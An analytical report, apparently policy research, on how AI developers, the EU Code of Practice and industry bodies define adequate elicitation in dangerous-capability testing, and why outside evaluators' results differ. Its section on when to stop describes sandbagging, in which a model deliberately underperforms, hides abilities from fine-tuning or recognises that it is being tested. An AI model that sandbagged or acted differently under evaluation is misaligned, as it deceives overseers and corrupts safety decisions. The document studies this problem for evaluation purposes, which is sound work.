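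The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers may comment on the reasoning, but Anthropic is obliged to get a full external review only in limited circumstances: when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Since the policy has no procedure for elicitation, that reviewer could hardly fault Anthropic for doing too little of it. (Anthropic handles regulatory requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, so the policy isn't a complete list of its duties.)

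### OpenAI's adversary and Google's products

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a fuller standard. The tests should approximate everything that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract from the model. Staff test a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds. They also match the tests to the access that attackers will have. If OpenAI plans to release the weights (the internal numbers that make up a model), the testers fine-tune the model, because attackers will be able to do so too.

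OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. But it doesn't say how much to add to that result to allow for the improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

The first version, from December 2023, was stricter in two ways. OpenAI planned to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, whether or not it meant to release the weights, and to test again whenever effective compute (a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms) more than doubled. Making fine-tuning depend on the planned release is reasonable if nobody steals the model. Under Anthropic's policy of the same period, testers were to assume that somebody might steal it. OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, so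 the 2025 wording may be out of date.

The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) focuses more on products than on attackers. Testers try to give a model suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. They look for early warning signs, using an alert level that a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical capability. If progress is too fast for the gap between the two to be safe, Google can test more often or change the alert level. When a model reaches the alert level, internal councils review what to do. A third version, issued in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered.

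Google also gave figures in the first version of its framework, from May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Within about two years, all three companies had published numerical rules about testing and then withdrawn or loosened them. All three may have wanted more freedom. Anthropic's explanation, that nobody knew how to justify the numbers, is also believable, and both could be true.

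### Appendix 3 of the EU code

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. The EU version is in some respects more demanding than the company frameworks it builds on. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the chapter's third appendix deals with evaluations.

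Companies that sign the Code agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and to minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. The Code mentions fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting the model's scaffolding, its tools and the computation it may use while it works. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, including the tools and scaffolding in products the company plans or knows of.

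This combines the adversary in OpenAI's framework with the products in Google's, and also requires the state of the art. In principle, a company can't justify a weak test by pointing to a weak attacker, because the attacker's ability sets only a minimum.

The appendix is most concrete about resources. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question; indicative qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent experience. Teams should have suitable access to the model, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal workings. They should also have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an indication of adequate time for most risks and methods.

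Twenty days is the only figure here that an outsider could check, and even that is only indicative. The qualifications are easy to check but don't measure skill at elicitation. A virologist and a machine learning engineer could both qualify without ever having got an agent to complete a long task it doesn't readily do.

Elsewhere in the chapter, signatories agree that when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they will leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements made after the test. As with OpenAI's lower bound, the company decides how large the margin is.

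| Text | Whose abilities the tester matches | Conditions of the test | Later improvement | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to early 2026 | Realistic attackers | No safety training; scaffolding, fine-tuning, expert prompts | Informal forecasts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Thresholds describe attackers, but testers have no duty to match them | Left open | Regular Risk Reports | The same two people |
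| OpenAI, April 2025 | The adversary in its threat model | Highest settings, few refusals, best scaffolds | Result counts as a lower bound | Leadership, after internal advice |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Likely builders of products | Suitable scaffolding and additions | Safety buffer | Internal councils |
| EU Code | Misuse actors and expected users, with the state of the art on top | Suitable access, including the least safeguarded version | Safety margin | The company, under the AI Office's supervision |

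### Whose state of the art?

The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers accept as best practice. This definition is fairly easy to apply to a published technique but harder to apply to elicitation, because some of the best methods may exist only inside the companies.

Suppose company A has found a way of summarising long runs that adds 15 points to its models' scores on hacking tasks, and has told nobody. Company B tests its own model with the best published methods. If "state of the art" means the best method anyone has, B has fallen short of it and has no way to tell. If it means the best method a diligent outsider could find, B has met it, but A could also meet it with the published methods while leaving its own discovery out of its safety tests. That would be absurd, so A at least should have to use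 its own method.

The most sensible reading is probably that a company must use the best published techniques and any better ones it knows. This makes the duty heavier for companies that know more, which seems right when the aim is to avoid underestimating a model. It also means two companies could run tests of very different strength and both comply.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of these models and receives reports from the companies that sign the Code, so it is better placed than anyone else to compare their methods. It could also narrow the term by publishing a dated list of techniques it expects to see. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models contain no such list and deal mainly with which models and companies the duties cover.

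### What the industry body describes and what it recommends

The Frontier Model Forum has published more on how developers decide that they have done enough elicitation. In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, it mostly describes what developers do, may do or are exploring. In its August 2025 report on third-party assessments, it states that prescribed standards do not exist yet.

The Frontier Model Forum makes recommendations only in its earlier brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which is much more general and has little on elicitation. The Forum advises evaluators to consult experts on the risk, use several kinds of prompt for each task, and test for adversarial as well as intended use. It also suggests generating prompts automatically, but doesn't say how many would be enough.

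The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment, which need different amounts of elicitation. In a relative assessment, the team compares a new model with one it has already tested, so it mainly has to prompt both in the same way. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of an attack scenario with and without the model. A bottleneck assessment falls between the two and tests for a particular ability that experts believe an attacker would need to cause serious harm, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. Stopping elicitation too early does the most harm in a bottleneck assessment, because a low score can persuade a developer that the model is safe without further safeguards.

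For bottleneck assessments, the Forum would calibrate elicitation effort to what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve "given their resources and available alternatives". An attacker who could get the same help more easily from a search engine or another developer's model wouldn't spend three months eliciting it from this one, so by this reasoning testers needn't either. That may be right about a given attacker, but every developer could then justify limited testing by citing the others' models as alternatives.

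Among the common good practices that the Frontier Model Forum lists are keeping versions of the model that rarely refuse, sometimes with extra fine-tuning for the dangerous ability, and working closely with the staff who did the model's later training. Teams also sort failures much as METR does, except that the middle category is for limits that only some adversaries could overcome. (The Forum lists METR's guidelines among its sources.)

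Some of the practices save work. If a model is only a small improvement on the last one, a team may use earlier assessments to estimate how much elicitation would add. For example, if elicitation raised the previous model's score by 12 points and the new model scores 45% without much effort, the team could put its real level at about 57%. This risks underestimating the new model if newer models gain more from the same elicitation, as the UK institute found with larger token budgets.

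Developers may also leave a margin for better elicitation techniques, or treat a result as valid only for a limited time. The time limit seems more honest to me, because nobody has to guess how large future gains will be.

The Frontier Model Forum followed the April report with technical reports on thresholds and mitigations. In August 2025, it also said it planned to relate its categories of third-party assessment to established standards for verification and accreditation, fields in which outsiders are used to checking against a fixed list.

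### For standards, and for rules

Anthropic's first year under its own policy provides evidence for both sides. Anthropic's updates page (2026) includes a self-review from October 2024 that lists where the company fell short.

Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, having spent the extra days improving the elicitation. It concluded that the deadline encouraged rushed work and extended the interval to six months. The case fits a common complaint about rules, that they measure a proxy for what matters and people eventually have to choose between the two.

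But the same review found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step) or best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best). In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The missing buffer was still easy to identify because the policy gave a specific number. If the policy had asked only for adequate caution, staff could have judged the same tests adequate.

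Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, since one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it would like third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are good enough. In February 2026, it also noted that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research increasingly required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A standard leaves more to judgment, which is a bigger drawback when the judgments are getting harder.

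Besides the fact that models change, another argument for standards is that a developer that knows the exact test can prepare for it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that publishing an evaluation's design makes it easier to game, and suggests showing outsiders only some of the prompts. Open-ended attacks on a model can also reveal weaknesses that a test agreed in advance would miss.

Outside assessors have the most to gain from rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that assessors structure their work inconsistently because they lack technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare. It also distinguishes between confirming a developer's result, by checking or repeating the developer's own tests, and probing the same claim with independent methods. An outsider needs the exact procedure to repeat a test, but a good standard is enough for independent probing. It may even be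 better than an exact procedure, because assessors who all followed the same procedure would miss the same things.

To repeat an evaluation, an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model, the original prompts and the scoring criteria, as well as a written rule. The Frontier Model Forum says the first three are often difficult to get. Some techniques also rely on company secrets, and repeating those exactly may be impossible even with a clear rule.

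### Two weeks and a rising score

Suppose a team is testing whether a model can carry out a certain kind of network attack, and the developer has decided that a score of 60% would call for stronger safeguards. On the development set, the model scores 40% on the fourth working day, 48% on the seventh and 53% on the tenth. The schedule allows two weeks, so the team stops there and reports that the model is below the threshold. (All the figures are invented, and the score on held-out tasks could differ.)

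Under a rule like Anthropic's old 1%, the team has done enough if it has spent the money. An outsider could confirm the spending in an afternoon but would learn nothing from it about the three scores.

The team also looks normal by the standard of industry practice. The Frontier Model Forum reports that bottleneck assessments take from a few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold, and longer if the first findings warrant deeper investigation. A rising score seven points below the threshold surely warrants it, but the Forum only describes what developers do, so the team has not broken any rule.

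If elicitation has to match the adversary's effort, how much is enough depends on the adversary. A student with a free weekend would have given up long before the tenth day, but a criminal group that expects to steal millions would be unlikely to stop while every few days of work brought it closer. If the developer had the criminal group in mind, the team did too little to meet the standard. A developer could also avoid that result by describing only the student in advance.

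Under OpenAI's approach, 53% is a lower bound, and the people who decide have to allow for a higher figure. The model stays below the threshold with a margin of 5 points but crosses it with a margin of 10, so two careful committees could come to opposite decisions.

The problem is clearest against the EU's 20 business days, because the team took half that time. An outsider could see this without any expertise, and the company would have to explain why ten days were adequate. But the other ten days might not have changed the result. If the team keeps gaining 5 points every three days, the model crosses the 60% threshold on about day 15. If the gains keep shrinking in the same proportion (8 points, then 5, then about 3), the score on day 20 is 59.6%, and the model crosses the threshold on about day 22. In that case a team could use the full 20 days and still stop just before the model crossed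 the threshold. It would then have to fall back on the Code's broader duty to minimise under-elicitation, which is a standard rather than a number.

A better rule would base the stopping point on how fast scores are still rising instead of on the number of days spent. Developers could require a team to continue until, say, six working days have added less than two points in total, or to publish the scores by date and treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. An outsider could check this, and the rule would go out of date more slowly than a token limit. The team in the example would have to continue or accept the safeguards.

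A team can satisfy the rule without eliciting the model well. If it spends six days rewording a prompt that already works, the score will stop rising even if the model could score higher with a better harness. An outsider could spot the problem only by reading the log of what the team tried and knowing enough about elicitation to notice what was missing.

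## Practices left to judgment: prompts, fine-tuning, subject expertise and when to stop

An outsider has to know what a good team would have tried in order to judge a team's log. The table shows how much four texts written for people who run tests would help with that, graded on the same scale as before.

| Practice | METR, 2024 | AI Security Institute, 2025 | International Network, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
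|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data separation | Procedure | Named practice | Setting | Silence |
| Logging | Reporting duty | Reporting duty | Procedure | Reporting duty |
| Inference settings | Setting for the token budget | Named practice | Reporting duty | Standard, with a reporting duty |
| Refusals | Procedure | Silence | Named practice for finding them | Reporting duty |
| Failure sorting | Procedure for clear cases | Named practice | Named practice | Named practice |
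| Harness design | Named practice, then standard | Named practice | Silence | Standard, with Codex as a floor |
| Prompt design | Named practice | Named practice, then standard | Named practice | Standard, as part of the harness |
| Fine-tuning | Named practice | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| Subject expertise | Silence | Named practice | Named practice for choosing and grading tests | Silence |
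| Stopping | Setting for the end, standard for the effort | Standard | Standard | Standard, with a reporting duty |

(The UK grades are for the institute's announcement of its checklist, not for the checklist.)

Published guidelines give evaluators the firmest instructions on separating data, keeping logs and sorting failures. The guidance on harnesses is loose, but a team can at least install one someone else has built. Teams have to rely much more on their own people for prompts, fine-tuning, subject expertise and deciding when to stop.

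### Prompts

Suppose a model is asked why a laboratory experiment failed, and it recommends repeating the step that caused the problem. A skilled tester reads the transcript and guesses why the model got it wrong. If the model misread a table of results, the tester reformats the table. If it was vague to avoid saying anything dangerous, the tester switches to a version that doesn't refuse. If it never considered contamination, the tester might split the question into smaller ones, and might conclude after a few attempts that the model lacks the knowledge. Each guess calls for a different test, and a team with two weeks can't run them all.

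The guidance lists some prompting techniques. The AI Security Institute suggests prompts that encourage strategic thinking or break a task into parts. The International Network says the format should suit the model, but doesn't explain how a tester can find out which format that is.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller description, though its subject is what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It includes sample passages about an imaginary model. In one, the team tries its elicitation on a representative subset of questions and reads the transcripts for spurious failures and faulty tools. The team then tests a range of prompts, tools and harnesses for each evaluation, while subject experts suggest techniques from their own field. For a test on modifying biological agents, the team tells the model to answer as a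 senior research scientist, requires step-by-step reasoning, and turns long protocols into a series of questions.

A newcomer could follow that order of work, though perhaps not at the same scale. The imaginary team has six full-time researchers for eight weeks, whereas METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

The newcomer would still not know which of these techniques helps with a given model. Developers could supply that knowledge by publishing ablations, which are results from the same test under different conditions, and McCaslin and colleagues ask for them. But ablations can easily mislead. In their own sample, an imaginary model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% when the team also raises the resource limits and keeps the best of five answers. The last step changes two things, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the extra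 11 points.

A language model can take over part of the search for good prompts by writing and testing hundreds of variants. This works best when a program can check the answers. On open-ended questions, another language model often grades the answers, and the search may then find wordings that raise the grader's scores without improving the answers. The International Network tells evaluators to compare such graders' scores with human judgments on a sample, which would catch some of these cases.

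### Fine-tuning

METR asked for at least basic fine-tuning in 2024. The elicitation advice that the International Network and OpenAI wrote for outside evaluators in 2026 leaves it out. This change is confined to texts for outsiders. The EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI's own 2025 framework and the Frontier Model Forum's account of developers' practices all still provide for fine-tuning. McCaslin and colleagues expect developers who fine-tune a model for a test to describe the data they used.

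Limited access may partly explain this, because an evaluator who can only send prompts can't retrain a model, but none of the texts gives this reason. It also doesn't apply to every reader. Some of the evaluators the International Network addresses host a model themselves, so they have its weights and could fine-tune it if they had the hardware and skill.

The original reasons for basic fine-tuning have weakened. METR wanted it to teach skills such as tool use, but developers now train their models in these before release. Developers can also give evaluators a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI did for METR, so evaluators don't have to train the refusals away. There is still a reason to train a model on the particular dangerous task being tested, because this might reveal an ability that the model is hiding or that prompts can't bring out.

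A tester who fine-tunes a model has to choose the examples, decide how many to use and when to stop, and judge whether training taught the model something new or only removed a bad habit. Training can also make a model worse. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which the version with safety measures scored higher than the version without them on two tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They suggest that training the model to be "helpful only", meaning it complies with every request, may have made it worse at the subject. A newcomer who assumed the unrestricted version was always stronger would have reported the lower score. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions.

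That useful piece of know-how is in a footnote. The guidance for evaluators contains almost nothing to help a newcomer decide how much training data to use or recognize when training has gone wrong.

### Subject expertise

Someone on the team has to recognise a good answer. In another of the sample passages in STREAM, the team generates five answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of five answers is right is

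1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

An attacker who knows the subject well enough to pick out the right answer gets close to 83%, while one who has to choose at random still gets 30%. Estimates of danger based on the same transcripts therefore vary widely with what the attacker knows.

The AI Security Institute imitates different kinds of attacker, but its announcement doesn't explain how a tester should imitate a particular level of expertise. The International Network puts expert assessment of models out of scope, though it mentions subject experts when discussing how to choose a benchmark and write grading criteria.

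McCaslin and colleagues give much more detail, but mainly about experts who grade answers or take the test themselves for comparison. They say developers should report the number of experts, their qualifications, how they were recruited and, for graders, how closely they agreed with each other. They mention experts who help with elicitation mostly in the sample passages, where the imaginary team consults outside specialists for 40 hours to validate its approach.

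Developers report bringing in expertise when they build tests. The evaluations of o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used tests from specialists such as SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific and Deloitte. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific on long-form questions about biological risk, and Anthropic worked with Faculty.ai on computational biology tasks.

Specialists may also know which form of a test can still tell two models apart. OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology test in a form where the model picks one correct option, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended form, where they had to identify every correct option. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier form had hidden the newer model's progress. (SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.)

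A score also means little without an expert comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added published scores from human experts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

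A team without a virologist can run all these tests and report the scores. But it probably won't know what follow-up question a virologist would ask after a half-right answer, and that question may lead the model to the full answer.

### When to stop

In the guidance for evaluators, METR's rule about the five biggest causes of failure comes closest to defining a stopping point. The advice in other texts is mostly to go as far as is feasible or relevant. METR also warned that detecting and correcting failures could take a lot of labour, which limits the rule in practice.

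Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they might work against their developers, examines in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* what a team must show before it can trust a low score. The paper defines a capability evaluation as something that yields an upper bound, a level of dangerous performance that a model won't exceed in a particular deployment. A measured score alone can't provide this, because somebody else might get better performance from the model. The developer also needs an argument that nobody will, and that the model won't perform better on its own.

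The simpler argument is about people. Testers stand in for attackers, so the developer has to show that its testers have at least as much labour and skill. In Redwood Research's example, a test team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model. A team can use this argument to decide when it has done enough, but only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. When better scaffolds appear, the developer has to test again. If it has published the weights, the potential attackers include every machine learning researcher in the world, and no test team can stand in for all of them.

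The argument about the model is harder. A model might do badly on a test on purpose to look safe, which is called *sandbagging*. It might also avoid harmful tasks out of habit, or imitate what a person would do when it could do better in its own way. Redwood Research sets out two arguments a developer could use to rule out these possibilities.

The first is for a developer that prompts a helpful-only model, and it has three premises:

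1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them, because they also appear during that training.
3. The remaining ones are unlikely.

Training probably removes an aversion to harmful tasks, as long as it includes some dangerous tasks. Sandbagging might survive, because a careful model would hold back only on the few tasks that matter most. The developer then depends on the third premise, and could argue that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend from earlier models, or that it does worse on harder problems, as models usually do.

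Redwood Research finds weaknesses in all three kinds of evidence. Nobody had rigorously tested whether models could plan such deception. Scores on many abilities are erratic, so a dip may mean nothing. Nobody knows what score to expect for an unusual ability, such as fooling a monitor that reads the model's internal activity.

Redwood Research thought that the models of its day were not capable of targeted sandbagging. More recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of those runs, and in none of the control runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, so it may have answered correctly because it knew it was being tested for alignment.

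The second argument is for a developer that fine-tunes the model on the dangerous ability itself. It also has three premises:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. Where training penalises underperformance, it removes it.

The first premise can fail because there are few dangerous tasks to train on. Redwood Research imagines ten, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on the task about colluding with other AI systems, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it. A model may also recognise its own writing, which could let it copy human examples faithfully during training but hold back when writing its own answers. Developers could make this harder by irregularly mixing human passages into the model's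 text.

The second premise fails if people can't produce or recognise the model's best work. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so training agents to copy the humans could make them worse. Redwood Research expects this problem to grow as models overtake people, although a person can spend a week checking five minutes of a model's work.

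There is a decent argument for the third premise. "Don't sandbag" is a simple rule, and a few examples should be enough to teach it, as they are for removing refusals. But a model might hold back on only one of 200 training tasks. That would lower its average score by at most half a percentage point, leaving training little to correct, even if that task is the dangerous one. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for what it tries, it could also avoid trying the strategies that work, so training would never reward them. Redwood Research thinks people could often solve this by telling the model which strategy to try. That may well be right, but someone has to know which strategy to suggest.

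A developer can test parts of this with a password-locked model, which shows an ability only when given a password. If elicitation recovers the ability without the password, that is some evidence that the same methods would work on a model that hides abilities without having been trained to. But a lock that people built may be easier to break than sandbagging that arises naturally, and developers can only lock away abilities they already know how to reveal.

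Redwood Research's argument undermines the most natural reason to stop, which is that the score has stopped rising. A score also levels off if the model is holding back and nothing the team tries can change that. Few outside teams could establish all the premises, since they would need a helpful-only model or access to fine-tuning. In the near term, Redwood Research doesn't require even developers to establish them all, and accepts simpler approximations if they are "legible and well-motivated".

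### What developers disclose

Reports on new models could fill some of these gaps, because developers have solved at least some of the problems for themselves. STREAM is a way to check how much these reports reveal. McCaslin and colleagues revised it using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. Three of the criteria concern elicitation: which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and what the team did to bring out the model's full abilities.

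To earn half a point on the third, a report has to list its methods, including the prompts, the way of sampling answers, the tools and any scaffolding. A full point requires much more detail:

- how the team designed its prompts, with examples if possible
- what data it used for any fine-tuning
- the limits on time or tokens
- sampling settings such as temperature

A developer can earn every point for a badly elicited test, since STREAM measures only disclosure.

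*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied these criteria to the three reports from spring 2025. Its three analysts had all worked on STREAM. For most tests, two of them separately graded every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The analysts also sent their grades to the companies and invited objections.

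Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the summary of results were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. Each report met fewer on its own. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. None of the three fully described its elicitation, though developers often included some basic information.

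These grades involve judgment, as the analysts acknowledge, and they cover only one season of reports. The analysts' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, but they had picked companies that already disclosed more than most. The gap isn't limited to biology, as the missing token budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' review show.

The omission makes the reports harder to use as evidence. OpenAI's report on o3 describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do. Without the elicitation details, a reader cannot estimate how far the model's real ability might exceed that bound.

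STREAM allows a developer to leave sensitive details out of its report if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. This keeps the details confidential, but nobody else learns how to elicit from them, and the independent party has to be able to recognise good elicitation.

### Why so little is in writing

A practice may be missing from the guidance because it changes with every model, is commercially valuable, would be dangerous to publish, is untested, or is hard to put into words. The evidence for these reasons differs between the four practices.

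The best-supported reason for leaving prompts to judgment is that advice goes out of date, since methods transfer poorly from one model to the next. The AI Security Institute's reliance on evolving norms also suggests that some of the work is hard to describe, but this reason seems weaker because the sample passages in STREAM describe a plausible way of working in about half a page. Some know-how may simply not have been written up yet. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* announces a resource that collects methods and practices from the institute's own evaluations, which it had not previously published in that form.

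Prompts and fine-tuning data could both plausibly have commercial value, but the evidence is thin. The analysts who compared the three reports suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers. Either reason could explain why OpenAI's guidance for evaluators is private.

Guidelines probably say little about fine-tuning more because methods are untested than because the details are dangerous. METR called its 2024 recommendations informed guesses, and Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Neither could tell a newcomer how many training examples are enough. Danger is a good reason to withhold a recipe for removing a model's safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the guidance for outsiders omits fine-tuning altogether.

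The strongest reason to leave subject expertise out of published guidelines is that describing it could be dangerous. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample question about modifying a pathogen, they blacked out the pathogen's name and the decisive steps of the answer. They also note that tacit knowledge, the kind acquired at the laboratory bench, can be hard to assess, so some of this expertise may also be hard to describe. But a developer could safely publish how many experts helped to write prompts, for how long and at what stage. Changes in the models explain little of the omission, because a virologist's knowledge remains useful when a model is replaced.

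Guidelines lack a stopping rule mainly because evidence is lacking. Nobody can say when a team has done enough without knowing how much another week of work usually adds. The International Network also treats it as an open question whether a cheaper version of an evaluation still counts as good practice. Commercial value and danger hardly explain the omission, since a stopping rule reveals no technique to a rival or an attacker. A developer might still prefer not to have a rule, because outsiders could use it to check whether the developer had stopped too soon.

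## Whether outside teams reach developers' results

If developers published everything the guidelines leave out, from their best prompts to their reasons for stopping, an outside team might still score lower than a developer's own staff. How much that matters depends on what the outsiders were trying to reproduce:

- *The same score*: they repeat the test with the developer's own setup and get the same number.
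- *The same capability estimate*: they build their own setup and find about the same level of ability.
- *The same safety decision*: their evidence supports the same choice, for instance on whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

In an invented example, a developer reports 45% on a test of hacking skill, and a score of 60% would call for stronger safeguards. One team copies the developer's setup and gets 44%. A second team builds its own harness and gets 25%. Both results support the developer's decision not to strengthen safeguards, although the second team missed nearly half of the capability the developer measured. If a third team builds a better harness and scores 65%, it has not reproduced the developer's result, but it is the only team whose work should change the decision.

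Elicitation guidelines are mostly meant to help teams estimate what a model can do. To reproduce the developer's score, a team mainly needs the developer's files. The safety decision can still be right after quite bad elicitation if the model is far from the threshold.

Readers sometimes get no score to compare. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement rules out an open conflict, but in the example above, a developer could honestly make it about the team that got 44%, and perhaps about the one that got 25%.

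### Other reasons for a gap

An outside team and the developer may not have tested the same model. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 and the released o3 the following April. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest set of puzzles, the preview scored 76% and the released model 41%, each at its low-compute setting. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that these were different models. The preview could use more computation and had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. ARC Prize ran both tests, so its skill is unlikely to explain the 35-point drop.

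Results also depend on which company hosts the model. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmark tests, calls the choice of host the biggest source of variation, especially for open models. Some hosts cut answers short. In one case, a fault in passing on requests made OpenAI's open model reason with the same effort whatever level the tester chose. The interface that carries the requests can also change scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a score 23 points higher on one customer-service benchmark with its own interface than with the standard one.

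Switching the harness can shift scores by a similar amount. Epoch found that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the switch changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the open model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

The computer on which an agent runs its programs can also affect its score. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a case in which the developer, Anthropic, rather than an outside team, couldn't match the published results. Its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed from the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded its memory allowance even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses. Anthropic reran the test with six different allowances, keeping the model, the harness and the tasks the same. The score rose by 6 points between the strictest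 setting and no limit.

Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra memory mostly prevented crashes and made no significant difference to the score. Beyond that, part of the gain came from letting the model use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages, to solve tasks it had failed before. Two teams could therefore give the model different tests even if both teams' computers worked properly.

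Evaluators also have to decide how to treat missing answers. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its high setting, only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks returned an answer. The model got 82% of those 37 right, which is 30% of all 100 tasks if the missing answers count as failures. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because too few tasks had returned answers. The unanswered tasks also tended to be harder, so the 82% probably overstates the model's accuracy.

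Better guidance could help with some of these causes. An experienced team picks a good harness, notices the crashes and asks which host to use, so a lack of know-how partly explains any gap in results that comes from those. Know-how can't help a team that has the wrong version of the model or isn't allowed to use it in the way the test requires.

### What access permits

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into the model itself, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels and match each to a term in the EU's Code of Practice: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art", and AL3 to "more innovative" arrangements. The table lists the parts of each level that matter most for elicitation. Each level also includes what the previous one provides.

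| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, versions that don't refuse, visible reasoning, filters that can be switched off | System prompt, available tools, brief statements about the developer's elicitation techniques | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, probabilities of output tokens | Inference settings, detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
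| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal activity, fine-tuning towards a goal of the evaluator's choice | Design of the developer's harness, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access can improve an estimate even if the evaluators are no more skilled. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right option on a multiple-choice question. A team that can only read answers might ask 25 times, and its estimate would have a standard error of about 9 points. A team that can see the token probabilities can read off the 30% at once. (This works only if the model answers directly. If it reasons first, the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning that came before it.)

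Charnock and colleagues judged the levels from public information about what companies provide, and they expect to revise them. On this scale, a developer that tells outsiders how it builds its own harness goes beyond the state of the art, even though for agents the harness probably affects the result more than most of the items at AL1 do.

In practice, outside evaluators often get less than AL1 because they aren't given enough time. They had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that teams with three weeks or less usually can't build a custom harness or rerun failed tests, and find only the obvious problems. Charnock and colleagues also found no developer that had given outsiders more than the Code's 20 days.

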